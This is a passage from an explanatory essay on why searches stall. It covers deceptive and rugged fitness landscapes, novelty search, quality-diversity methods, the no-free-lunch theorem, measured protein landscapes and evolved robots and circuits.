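This gives 11 strings for five bits, and each further pair of bits roughly doubles the length. For odd *n*, the path has 3 · 2⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² − 1 strings, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for 101 bits. A climber that starts at the bottom and flips one random bit at a time has only one way up at each point, so it needs about 101 evaluations per step. At a million evaluations a second, the climb would take about 11,000 years.

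A search that can flip two bits at once does far better. Changing the first two bits from 00 to 11 moves it from the first half of the path to the matching point in the second half, and each later pair of bits offers a similar shortcut. With 101 bits, the search needs at most 50 such jumps. Each takes up to about 28,000 evaluations on average when the mutation rate is 1/*n*, for a total of up to about 1.4 million evaluations, or less than two seconds. Horn and colleagues' path is therefore an obstacle to climbers that flip one bit at a time, although designers of test problems can space the path out so that every shortcut requires more simultaneous flips.

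Artem Kaznatcheev proved more general results in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019). He first considered objectives in which no two changes are each harmful alone but beneficial together. These objectives have a single peak, but he showed that for some of them the number of steps a climber takes to reach it grows exponentially with the number of parts, whether the climber picks improvements at random or always takes the largest one.

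He also showed that for the NK model with *K* of 2 or more, finding any local peak is among the hardest problems in PLS, a class of problems in which it is easy to check whether a solution has a better neighbour. Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm can solve all the problems in PLS quickly. If they are right, no search method can quickly find even a local peak on every NK objective, including methods that sometimes accept worse designs.

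These are worst-case results. On a typical NK objective with the maximum *K*, peaks are so common that a climber gets stuck after only a few steps. Kaznatcheev's results matter most when a run's score is still rising as the budget ends. A rising score does not show that a peak is near, so a little more time may not be enough to reach one.

### The Royal Road

In the early 1990s, many researchers expected genetic algorithms to beat hill climbers on difficult problems, because recombination can join partial solutions found in different strings. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) built an objective to suit genetic algorithms. It divided a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits and gave 8 points for each block that was all 1s. It also gave bonuses of 16 points for completing particular pairs of neighbouring blocks, 32 for either half of the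 string, and 64 for the whole string.

A genetic algorithm found the all-ones string faster when Mitchell and colleagues removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, which they had expected to help. With a population of 128, it took 590 generations on average with the bonuses and 427 without them. When the bonuses were in place, the algorithm took 1,022 generations without recombination, and a hill climber never found the string in 50 runs of 256,000 evaluations.

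They traced the slowdown to an effect they later called hitchhiking. Suppose one string completes a pair of blocks. With the bonus it has at least 32 points, compared with 8 for a string with only one complete block, so its copies take over the population within a few generations. Those copies also carry whatever 0s the string had elsewhere. If another string had completed a block at the far end, that block may disappear, and the population has to find it again.

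The bonuses rewarded progress towards the right answer, since every complete block is part of the best string. But selection copies whole strings, so a large reward for one part also spreads the faults in the rest. In Lenski and colleagues' Avida experiment, by contrast, rewards for simpler functions allowed programs to evolve EQU. Partial credit can speed up or slow down a search, depending partly on the size of the rewards.

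In a follow-up paper, *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest kept only the 8 points for each block and compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers over 200 runs.

| Method | Average evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Hill climber that flips one random bit and accepts ties | 6,179 |
| Two other hill climbers | No success within 256,000 |

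The successful climber needed about a tenth as many evaluations as the genetic algorithm. An incomplete block scores nothing, so each block is a small needle in a haystack, and a climber that accepts ties can drift until it completes one. On average it takes 301 evaluations to complete a single block of eight bits. With eight blocks the search slows down as it goes, because more and more of the flips fall inside blocks that are already complete. The expected total is about

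301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549,

which is close to the measured figure.

Mitchell and colleagues then worked out how fast perfect recombination could be. Their idealised algorithm draws a new random string at each step and immediately copies any newly completed block into a saved string. It needs about 2⁸ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700 evaluations, because each new string tests all eight blocks at once. The algorithm would be useless in practice, as it has to know in advance which blocks matter, but it shows that the problem suited recombination. The real genetic algorithm was nearly 90 times slower. Mitchell and colleagues attributed part of this gap to hitchhiking, which made the strings too similar to provide independent tests of each block.

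They then tried to reduce hitchhiking with weaker selection and a larger population. On a 128-bit problem with smaller rewards, the genetic algorithm completed a group of four neighbouring blocks about twice as often as the hill climber. Neither method completed a group of eight within a million evaluations. The original tenfold difference therefore reflects one genetic algorithm and its settings more than recombination in general.

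In *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, Forrest and Mitchell (1993) examined another family of functions on which a hill climber had beaten a genetic algorithm. They concluded that several independent factors make a search difficult and that researchers had focused too much on deception.

### Rewarding new behaviour in a maze

Lehman and Stanley proposed a more radical response to deception: ignoring the objective while searching. They tested this with a simulated robot in a maze, controlled by a small neural network. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest walls, and four showed the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT altered the network's connections and gradually added new ones.

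The ordinary fitness function scored each robot by its straight-line distance from the goal when its time ran out. The harder of two mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal, while the correct route first led away from it. A robot stuck in one of those dead ends therefore scored better than one partway along the correct route.

Novelty search replaces this score with a measure of how unusual the robot's behaviour is. Lehman and Stanley described behaviour by the robot's final position, and defined the novelty of a position *x* as

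ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) · [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries. A robot scores well if it ends up somewhere that few others have. The program checks whether each robot has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

| Method on the hard maze | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
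| Distance to the goal | 3 |
| Random selection | 4 |
| Novelty | 39 |

Each run was limited to 250,000 evaluations, and successful novelty search runs took about 35,000 on average. (A later passage of the paper gives 4 successes for the distance score, but the difference is too small to matter.) NEAT's built-in method for keeping its population diverse wasn't enough to overcome the dead ends. On the easier maze, novelty search and the distance score both succeeded every time, but the distance score took about three times as long.

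The search failed in the hard maze with one particular fitness function. A designer with a map of the maze could easily have written one based on the remaining distance along the corridors, which would have rewarded progress along the right route. Lehman and Stanley's argument is about ambitious problems where nobody can identify in advance the intermediate designs, or "stepping stones", that lead to a solution.

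They found a similar but smaller difference with a simulated two-legged robot. Controllers evolved for novelty walked 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for controllers evolved to walk as far as possible.

### When novelty search fails

Novelty search worked in the maze partly because the walls limited what the robots could do. There are countless ways to set a neural network's weights, but every robot ends up somewhere on the same small floor, which includes the goal. Once the search has reached the easy places, the robots have to navigate better to reach new ones.

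Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the outer walls. A robot could then reach new positions by wandering further into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the distance score did no better, solving it in 2.

The success of novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Robots in opposite parts of the maze counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal, so a robot that had found the right route could get a low novelty score because many others were in a dead end at the same distance.

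A coarse description did much less harm if it still distinguished distant places. With the floor divided into a grid of just 16 squares, the search still succeeded, though it took about 117,000 evaluations. Performance also didn't drop significantly with a very detailed description, which recorded the position 200 times during each run and so gave a behaviour space with 400 dimensions. Lehman and Stanley think this is because NEAT starts with small networks, which can produce only fairly simple paths.

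Novelty search can work in a large behaviour space, but only with either limits on what the designs can do or an algorithm that tries simple behaviours first. It also needs a designer who can say which differences in behaviour matter. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective.

### Pictures that people found without looking for them

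Picbreeder was a website where users bred pictures. It showed 15 images, each drawn by a small neural network, and the user picked the ones they liked as parents of the next 15. Users could publish their results for others to continue from. Most pictures that such networks can draw are meaningless blobs, but users found thousands of interesting ones, including a butterfly after 90 generations and a skull after 74.

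In *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used the website's evolutionary algorithm to try to evolve some of these pictures again, rewarding images for resembling the original. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) reports that none of 20 runs of 30,000 generations reproduced the skull. Woolley and Stanley explain that the ancestors of an interesting picture often look nothing like it, so selecting for resemblance eliminates them.

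The experiment shows that resemblance to the target picture was a poor guide for this search, because a solution existed and the algorithm could represent it. It is weaker evidence that people search better without a goal. Picbreeder's users could succeed by finding anything worth keeping, while the automated runs had to find one particular picture. If the users had been given a picture of the skull and told to breed it, they might have failed too. The 74 generations also cover only the lineage that happened to produce the skull, and leave out all the lineages that produced something else or nothing.

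The result also depends on the search method. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) successfully used gradient descent to train a network to draw the same skull. Gradient descent can calculate how each weight affects each pixel, so it doesn't need to go through intermediate pictures that look interesting. The trained network drew the same picture as the evolved one, but its internal organisation was "fractured" and "entangled", whereas separate parts of the evolved network controlled meaningful features. If this pattern holds more widely, networks trained on a fixed target could be harder to adapt afterwards even when they meet the target, but one small picture network isn't enough evidence that the pattern is general.

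### Combining scores with variety

The simplest way to combine novelty search with objective-based search is to reward novelty and progress at the same time. Lehman and Stanley report that when another researcher tried this on the same maze problem, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with the distance score found more exact ones. This is consistent with a weakness they acknowledge: novelty search does not specifically reward improving a solution once it has found one. Woolley and Stanley object that adding back a deceptive objective, even partially, also brings back the deception.

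Quality-diversity algorithms try to avoid this by limiting which designs compete with each other. Gravina and colleagues describe their aim as a population that is as diverse as possible and in which every member performs well. The best-known example, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells.
2. The algorithm picks a design from an occupied cell, alters it and evaluates the result.
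3. It works out which cell the new design belongs to.
4. It keeps the new design if the cell is empty or if the new design scores higher than the one already there.

In the maze, the features could be the robot's final position. A robot that ends up far from the goal then never competes with one in a dead end near it, so the objective can't eliminate the right route. The score still matters within each cell, where it could, for example, favour robots that reach their final position sooner. Novelty search with local competition also compares each design's performance only with that of similarly behaving designs, but it doesn't use a grid.

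MAP-Elites rewards improvement, as objective-based search does, and keeps unpromising designs, as novelty search does. Like novelty search, it depends on a good description of behaviour. If the designer divides each feature into ten levels, two features give 100 cells and six give a million, and a search with a limited budget can fill only a small part of the larger grid. If the features don't distinguish important intermediate designs from others, the algorithm may discard those designs when higher-scoring ones fall in the same cell.

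The approach has spread to searches that use language models. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has language models rewrite programs and stores the results in a database based partly on MAP-Elites. Automatic tests still score every program, but the system can return to different kinds of program instead of always building on the best one so far.

Another option is to ask a judge which designs look promising instead of defining the features in advance. Woolley and Stanley let a person select robots in Lehman and Stanley's mazes and request short bursts of novelty search or optimisation between selections. This combination solved the mazes three to four times as fast as novelty search alone. But people get tired, and one user typically lasts only 10 to 20 generations per session.

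*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the people on Picbreeder with vision-language models, which can interpret both images and text. The models chose which pictures to breed, and one run produced a skull. The paper checked the network behind this skull for the kind of organisation found in the original evolved skull, and describes the result as promising. The automated version left out website features such as image titles, tags, the editors' picks and the ability to browse the archive further, which may have helped people find good pictures to continue from.

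## How the size of the design space matters

The size of a design space can matter a great deal or very little, depending on the objective. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, but if the objective counts correct bits, the one-parent search from the earlier sections finds the target in about 17,000 evaluations. There are only about a million strings of 20 bits, but if the objective gives every string except the target the same score, even the best possible search needs more than 500,000 evaluations on average to find it.

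### Three objectives on the same strings

The table below adds a third objective, which counts only the correct bits before the first mistake. If the target is 11111, the string 11011 scores 2, although four of its bits are correct. This objective gives less guidance than a full count because it ignores everything after the first mistake.

| Bits | Designs | Count of correct bits | Count of leading correct bits | Needle |
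|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 130 | 340 | 520,000 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 440 | 2,100 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1,100 | 8,600 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 17,000 | 860,000 | 5.4 × 10³⁰⁰ |

The last three columns give the average number of evaluations. The two counting columns are for the one-parent search with a mutation rate of 1/*n*, and the needle column is for the best possible search.

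*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) derives the cost of counting leading bits. If the first *i* bits are correct and the next is wrong, an improvement has to flip that next bit and leave the first *i* alone. With a mutation rate of *p*, this has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. The bits further along have not yet affected the score, so each is equally likely to be right or wrong, and on average the search has to correct only half of the positions itself. The average total is therefore

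½ · [1/*p* + 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) + … + 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹)],

which is about 0.86*n*² when *p* = 1/*n*.

Going from 50 to 100 bits multiplies the number of evaluations needed by about 2.4 for the full count, 4 for the leading count and 10¹⁵ for the needle. At a billion evaluations a second, finding a needle among 100-bit strings would take about 2 × 10¹³ years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. At the same speed, a search using the full count on 1,000 bits would take 17 millionths of a second.

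Tuning the search has a much smaller effect than changing the objective. According to *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, the best fixed mutation rate for the leading count is about 1.59/*n*, which lowers the running time by about 10%, from 0.86*n*² to 0.77*n*².

These figures are a reason to be careful with general claims about search methods. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021) write in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* that genetic algorithms have a strong advantage in large spaces and "thrive in contexts where information and solution structure are scarce". Genetic algorithms can find solutions in some enormous spaces, but only when the scores provide some guidance, and a needle-in-a-haystack fitness function provides almost none.

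### Number, share and distance

When people call a design space "too big to search", they may mean that it contains too many designs, that too small a share of them are acceptable, or that a typical starting point is too many steps from an acceptable design.

The number of designs can grow without making the search harder. Suppose we add 80 bits that have no effect to a needle problem on 20 bits. The number of designs rises from about a million to about 10³⁰, but the number of acceptable designs rises by the same factor, from 1 to 2⁸⁰. One design in 1,048,576 is still acceptable, so random sampling still needs about a million evaluations to find one.

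The share of designs that count as solutions depends on how demanding the designer is. About one in 35 100-bit strings matches a given target in at least 60 places, so a designer who accepts any of those can find one by drawing a few dozen strings at random. If the designer requires at least 90 matches, the share falls to about one in 6.5 × 10¹⁶, and finding one by drawing a billion random strings a second would take about two years. If all 100 places must match, the share is about one in 10³⁰.

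The number of steps needed to reach a target grows much more slowly than the number of possible designs. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings but adds only one to the greatest possible distance between two of them. A random 100-bit string is about 50 single-bit changes from the target, and no string is more than 100 away. A search with good guidance can therefore find the target quickly even in a vast space.

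A short distance to an acceptable design isn't enough to make a search easy, though. In each row of the table, the three objectives have the same number of designs, the same single acceptable design and the same typical distance to it. The amount of searching required differs only because the objectives assign scores to the designs differently.

### Covering a continuous space

Many designs consist of continuous measurements, such as lengths and angles, so the number of candidates is infinite. Suppose a design has *d* such measurements, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The design space is then a *d*-dimensional box. If we divide it into cells with sides of length ε and test one design in each, we need

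(1/ε)ᵈ

evaluations. With ε = 0.1, this is 100 for two dimensions, a million for six and 10²⁰ for 20. At a billion evaluations a second, the 20-dimensional search would take about 3,000 years. Halving the spacing would multiply that by another million.

If the designer knows only that the objective is smooth, meaning that the score can't change faster than some fixed rate, no method can do much better in the worst case. Smoothness rules out a tall, narrow spike, but the score could still be 0 everywhere except for a low bump inside one cell. Finding that bump would be a needle-in-a-haystack problem with (1/ε)ᵈ places to look.

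A stronger assumption about the objective removes the problem. If the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each measurement, the designer can adjust the measurements one at a time. Trying ten values for each of 20 measurements then takes at most 200 evaluations instead of 10²⁰. If the objective is a round bowl and the search can calculate its slope, the slope points straight towards or away from the bottom in any number of dimensions. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions when the designer knows too little about the objective.

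### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all black-box searches perform equally well on average over all possible objectives. More precisely, take a finite set of designs, a finite set of possible scores, and any two search methods *A* and *B* that never test the same design twice. For any sequence of scores *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ,

Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *A*) = Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *B*),

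where both sums run over every possible objective *f*, with equal weight. Any measure of performance based on the scores found therefore has the same average for *A* and *B*, and one of them could be a search that picks designs at random.

Suppose there are four designs and each can score 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible objectives. A search has tested two designs, and one scored 0 and the other 1. Four of the 16 objectives fit these results. The third design scores 1 under two of those four and 0 under the other two, and the same is true of the fourth design, so the results give no reason to prefer either one.

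We can't conclude from this theorem that real searches are hopeless, because its average covers every way of assigning scores to designs, and in nearly all of them the scores have no pattern. With 20-bit designs and scores of 0 or 1, there are 2^1,048,576 objectives. Programs of up to 10,000 bits can describe fewer than 2^10,001 of them, a negligible share. A fitness function that someone can write in a page of code is therefore very unusual, and we can't use the theorem to predict how a search will perform on it.

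Random search isn't always slow, either. If we give each design a score of 0 or 1 at random, about half of them score 1, and a random search needs two attempts on average to find one. *The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) cites earlier results that random sampling does well on most objectives for this reason. The theorem compares methods, and two methods can perform equally because both succeed.

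Montañez also cites a sharper version of the theorem, which says that all methods are equal on average over any set of objectives that is "closed under permutation". A set is closed under permutation if shuffling an objective's scores among the designs always produces another objective in the set. The set of all needles is closed because moving the single 1 to another string gives another needle. The set of objectives that count correct bits, with one for each possible target, is not closed, because shuffling the scores would put high and low scores next to each other at random and the result would no longer be a count of correct bits. So all methods are equal on average over needles, but some may be much better than others on objectives that count correct bits.

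### The bound on favourable problems

Montañez asks how many problems a single search method can be good at. He defines a problem as a set of acceptable designs together with a source of information, such as a fitness function. If *p* is the share of designs that are acceptable, and *q* is the average probability that one evaluation hits an acceptable design, he proves that

share of problems with *q* ≥ *q*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *p*/*q*ₘᵢₙ.

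For any fitness function, the method spreads its evaluations over the design space with probabilities that add up to 1. Averaged over every possible location of the acceptable designs, the probability of hitting one is *p*. If more than a fraction *p*/*q*ₘᵢₙ of the problems had a probability of at least *q*ₘᵢₙ, the average would be higher than *p*, so at most that fraction can.

With 100 bits, one acceptable string and a required success rate of one in 1,000 evaluations, the bound is about 8 × 10⁻²⁸, so a method can do this well on at most about one in 10²⁷ problems. At the same success rate, a fixed fitness function can guide a given method to at most 1,000 possible targets, however large the space is.

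As with no free lunch, it matters what the count includes. Montañez pairs every possible target with every possible fitness function, including functions that are misleading or unrelated to the target. But designers choose a fitness function based on what they want. As Montañez notes, they typically define an acceptable design as one that scores above some threshold, which connects the score to the target.

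Critics of no-free-lunch results object that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Montañez replies that problems that favour a given method are a small proportion of the total, whatever the distribution of real problems is. This is correct as a count, but a small set of problems can account for most of those that people actually try to solve. He acknowledges this when he says that a net gain requires the distribution to be biased towards problems that favour the method. The bound therefore shows that a method is unlikely to match a problem well by chance, but not that good matches are rare in engineering, where people work to create them.

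He also proves that a method's chance of success is limited by how much information the fitness function contains about the target. This result is more optimistic, but it doesn't distinguish easy objectives from hard ones. A complete table of a needle function's scores identifies the target, and so does a complete table of correct-bit counts, so the limit is the same for both. The needle function is harder to search because a search evaluates only one entry at a time, and a typical entry in the needle's table reveals almost nothing about the target.

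### How extra weights can bring solutions closer

A larger space can be easier to search. Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, yet gradient descent usually brings their training loss close to zero.

One reason is that the nearest solution can be closer in a larger space, as a very simple model shows. Suppose the model's output is the sum of *d* weights, all of which start at 0, and the output has to be 1. With one weight, there is only one solution, and the weight has to move by 1. With two weights, the solutions form a line, and with three they form a plane. With 100 weights, moving each by 0.01 is enough, and the straight-line distance from the start to the nearest solution is 1/√100, or 0.1. In general, the distance is 1/√*d*.

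Real networks are far more complicated, and this advantage has limits. The extra weights must affect the output, unlike the 80 unused bits in the earlier example. The loss must also give a usable slope, and some losses produce gradients that shrink as the model grows. Each evaluation takes more computation in a larger network. Training also depends on settings such as the step size, and Montañez says deep learning is well known for being sensitive to them. A low training loss means only that the network fits its training examples, which may not be what the designer ultimately wants.

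### Routes around a peak

Extra options can also remove a local peak. Suppose a machine has two parts, each with a setting of 0 or 1. Design 00 scores 5, designs 10 and 01 each score 3, and design 11 scores 8. A climber at 00 is stuck, because either change alone makes the machine worse. Now suppose the first part gains a third setting, 2, which increases the space from four designs to six, and that design 20 scores 6 and design 21 scores 7. The climber can then go from 00 to 20, then to 21 and finally to 11, improving at every step.

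Biologists have argued about how often this happens since the 1930s. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) recounts that Sewall Wright expected "innumerable" peaks separated by valleys, whereas Ronald Fisher suspected that true peaks were rare. Fisher reasoned that a level point is a peak only if the ground falls away in every direction. If each of *d* directions were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of a peak would be 1/2ᵈ, or about one in a million for 20 dimensions.

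But a larger space has more places where a peak could be. In the NK model from the previous section, when every part depends on every other, going from ten parts to 20 raises the number of peaks from about 93 to about 50,000, even though the share of designs that are peaks falls from one in 11 to one in 21.

In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (2016), Wu, Dai and colleagues looked for routes around such traps in GB1, a real protein that binds to antibodies. They varied four positions, each of which can hold any of 20 amino acids, giving 160,000 variants. They examined about 20,000 cases in which two changes were each harmful alone but beneficial together. In more than 40% of these cases, temporarily using a different amino acid at one of the two positions opened a route, as in the machine example. Temporarily changing one of the other two positions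 opened a route in fewer than 20%.

These percentages may not carry over to other proteins. Wu and colleagues chose the four positions for their unusually strong interactions. They also counted any change of amino acid as one step, although some changes require more than one DNA mutation. With only two other positions available, there were few possible routes through the rest of the protein, and the number of such routes grows with the protein's length.

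Adding dimensions doesn't make a search more likely to reach a high peak if the scores have no pattern. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes by Adaptive Walks*, simulated hill climbing on random fitness functions, using designs with five to ten positions and four options at each. As the number of designs rose from about 1,000 to about a million, the share of climbs that ended on one of the highest 14% of peaks stayed at about 25%.

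### Measured landscapes

*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence that a rugged objective can be easy to climb. The researchers edited nine DNA letters in the gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks in the bacterium *E. coli*, and measured how well almost all of the 262,144 possible variants grew in the presence of the drug.

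Only 7% of the variants produced a working enzyme, and most of the landscape's 514 peaks were low. But when Papkou and colleagues simulated a million climbs, 76.5% reached one of the 74 high peaks, in an average of 5.6 steps. Each variant has 27 neighbours, so a program that tested all of them before every step would use about 180 evaluations per climb. Random draws would take about 3,500 evaluations to find a high peak.

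However, the simulated climbs had a favourable start because Papkou and colleagues first removed non-working variants whose neighbours were all non-working too, and then kept only the largest connected group, which contained 52% of all variants. This removed much of the plateau, where a climb would have had little to guide it. When Li and Zhang repeated the analysis with the removed variants included, they counted 4,055 peaks, and 69.1% of climbs reached the top 14% of them. That is a weaker test, because the top 14% included 567 peaks instead of 74.

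It is also unclear how much the number of dimensions helped. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) links the result to a theory that high-dimensional landscapes are more likely to have accessible routes between designs. But Papkou and colleagues found that detours around obstacles did not play a major role. The shortest uphill route to a high peak averaged 6.65 steps, slightly more than the 6.06 steps of the most direct route. Papkou and colleagues suggest that the high peaks were easy to reach partly because they depended on either of two chemically similar amino acids, and so shared one large region with uphill routes to them.

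Li and Zhang repeated the simulation on five other measured landscapes to test whether the finding was general. Across all six, the share of climbs that reached the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. They also corrected a claim that the enzyme's landscape had about as many peaks as a random one. It had about 9% as many, or 35% if the comparison shuffled only the scores of working variants. The landscape was therefore less rugged than first thought, and its high success rate was about what Li and Zhang's simple model would predict for that ruggedness.

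A smaller design space can be much harder to search. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) studied short stretches of DNA where proteins bind to control genes. Each of the three landscapes had 65,536 possible designs, a quarter as many as in the enzyme study, but more than 2,000 peaks. Only about 10% of simulated populations reached a strong peak, though that was significantly more than on comparable random landscapes. After quality checks, they had data for only 49% to 66% of the designs in each landscape, so some routes to the peaks may be missing from the data.

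How hard a landscape is to search also depends on whether an engineer needs a good protein or the best one. Li and Zhang found that climbs on the GB1 landscape often reached high peaks. But *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens* reports simulations in which a search guided only by fitness found the highest GB1 peak only by chance. Novelty search alone never found it, while a combination of the two found it in fewer than 25 generations on average.

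These experiments cover at most 15 positions, whereas whole genes have hundreds or thousands. Li and Zhang warn that their results may not apply at that scale. They cite theoretical work suggesting that in very large spaces, valleys become less of an obstacle, and the harder task is to find a better design among many that are equally good. Searches would then stall mainly on plateaus, not local peaks.

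## Evolved robots, circuits and programs

Each artificial objective in the earlier sections has one known fault. When people try to evolve a robot, circuit or program for practical use, the score, the encoding, the way the search alters designs and the size of the design space may all contribute to a stall. The most informative cases are those where someone changed one of these and ran the search again.

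### The bootstrap problem

Evolutionary robotics uses evolutionary algorithms to design robot controllers, usually neural networks that turn sensor readings into motor commands. The design space is the set of all possible network weights. Nelson (2003) points out in *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics* that the designer generally knows the task but not which motor commands will accomplish it, so the search has to be guided by how well the robot performs the task as a whole.

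If the task is hard, every robot in the first generation may score zero, which researchers call the bootstrap problem. Selection then has no basis for choosing between robots, so the search in effect draws random controllers until one scores. Suppose that one random controller in 10,000 scores above zero and each generation has 100 robots. There is a 99% chance that the whole first generation scores zero, and the search needs about 100 generations on average to find a robot that scores. If a trial on a real robot takes one minute, this takes about a week of continuous testing, or 19 years if only one controller in ten million scores.

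Changing the kind of robot can reduce the number of designs that score zero under the same fitness function. When Kriegman and colleagues generated random soft robots, those that changed shape during their lives were more likely to move at all, because each one passed through a range of shapes. This gave the search an easier start, even though these robots needed 48 genes instead of 24, which doubled the number of dimensions in the design space.

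Most remedies change the fitness function. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis group fitness functions by how much the designer must know about how to perform the task. At one extreme, the designer supplies examples of correct motor commands. In between, the designer might reward particular behaviours, such as driving fast and keeping away from walls. At the other extreme, an "aggregate" function measures only whether the robot completed the task. Aggregate functions leave the search free to find solutions that the designer hasn't thought of, but they are the most prone to the bootstrap problem. Rewarding particular behaviours makes it easier for the search to get started, but also steers it towards the designer's own idea of a solution.

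Nelson's robots played capture the flag against each other, and he wanted to select them only on whether they won. But if no robot can reach the flag, every game is a draw, so a tournament alone doesn't solve the bootstrap problem. He therefore used a fitness function with two modes. The first rewarded minimal competence while the population was still unable to play, and the second counted only wins and losses.

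Later reviews treat this as a general problem. Stéphane Doncieux and Jean-Baptiste Mouret (2014), in *Beyond Black-Box Optimization*, distinguish changes to what counts as a good solution from "process helpers", which only help the search find one. Fernando Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Open Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, still list the bootstrap problem as unsolved, alongside deception and the choice of encoding. Much of the work on robot control has since moved to reinforcement learning, where the same problem occurs when the robot almost never earns a reward.

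### Prey capture in stages

Another way to get a search started is to begin with an easier task. Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen (1997) tested this on prey capture, in which a neural network controls an agent that chases moving prey. The agent can sense the prey only at close range, so on the hard version of the task it has to remember where the prey went.

Evolving networks directly on the hard version failed. Gomez and Miikkulainen write that direct evolution on tasks of this kind often produces mechanical strategies, such as moving back and forth, which help the agent cope but don't work well in new situations. In *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior*, a summary of their paper, Helman writes that such tasks are difficult because the agent has to take a series of steps that nobody can evaluate individually, under varying conditions. A mechanical strategy earns some score,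 so a population stuck on one has got past the bootstrap problem and reached a local peak.

Gomez and Miikkulainen then started with easy prey and made the task harder in steps, first giving the prey a longer head start and later making it faster. At each transition they took the best network so far and evolved modifications to it, which restored variety to a population that had become uniform. This produced more effective and more general behaviour than evolving networks directly on the hard task. The staged search found good networks, so the encoding could represent them, and the direct search had failed for lack of guidance.

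Dividing a task into stages can greatly reduce the number of evaluations a search needs. Suppose a random controller has a one-in-a-billion chance of performing the final task. If there are three stages, and a single change has a one-in-1,000 chance of taking a controller from one stage to the next, the search needs about 3,000 evaluations instead of a billion.

But each stage has to prepare the population for the next. An agent that first learns to catch stationary prey doesn't need a memory, and if the whole population converges on networks without one, the next stage could be harder than if the search had started with it. Poorly chosen stages can do worse than direct evolution, and there is no general method for choosing good ones.

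### Circuits that evolve and circuits that don't

In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits, so there were about 7 × 10⁵⁴¹ possible designs. He scored a circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones, so even a slight difference scored better than none. With a population of 50, the search found a working circuit after about 3,500 generations, or 175,000 evaluations.

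Evolving digital multipliers has been much harder. In the usual encoding, called Cartesian genetic programming, a candidate is a list of logic gates, each of which takes its two inputs from the circuit's inputs or from earlier gates. The score is the total number of correct output bits over every possible combination of inputs. The table below shows how the problem grows, assuming four types of gate and as many gates as in a conventional multiplier.

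| Bits in each number | Gates | Input combinations | Output bits to check | Possible circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 6 × 10²² |
| 3 | 30 | 64 | 384 | 2 × 10¹⁰³ |
| 4 | 64 | 256 | 2,048 | 7 × 10²⁴⁹ |
| 8 | 320 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 | 10¹⁶¹³ |

David Hodan, Vojtech Mrazek and Zdenek Vasicek (2020) report that the largest multiplier anyone had evolved from random circuits multiplied two five-bit numbers. Larger multipliers are harder to evolve partly because each extra bit in both numbers quadruples the computation needed for a full evaluation and enlarges the design space. But Thompson's design space was far larger than that of the four-bit multiplier, so the number of designs can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a larger share of his designs were acceptable, or his score guided the search better.

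The multiplier score is graded, but much of it is uninformative. A two-bit multiplier that always outputs 0 gets 50 of the 64 output bits right, because most of the bits in the correct answers are 0. Adding one AND gate for the lowest bit of the product raises the score to 54, which is useful guidance. The highest bit is 1 only for 3 × 3, so a circuit that ignores it loses only one point. A correct adder inside the circuit also adds nothing to the score until it is connected to an output. The EQU experiment, by contrast, rewarded the simpler functions separately.

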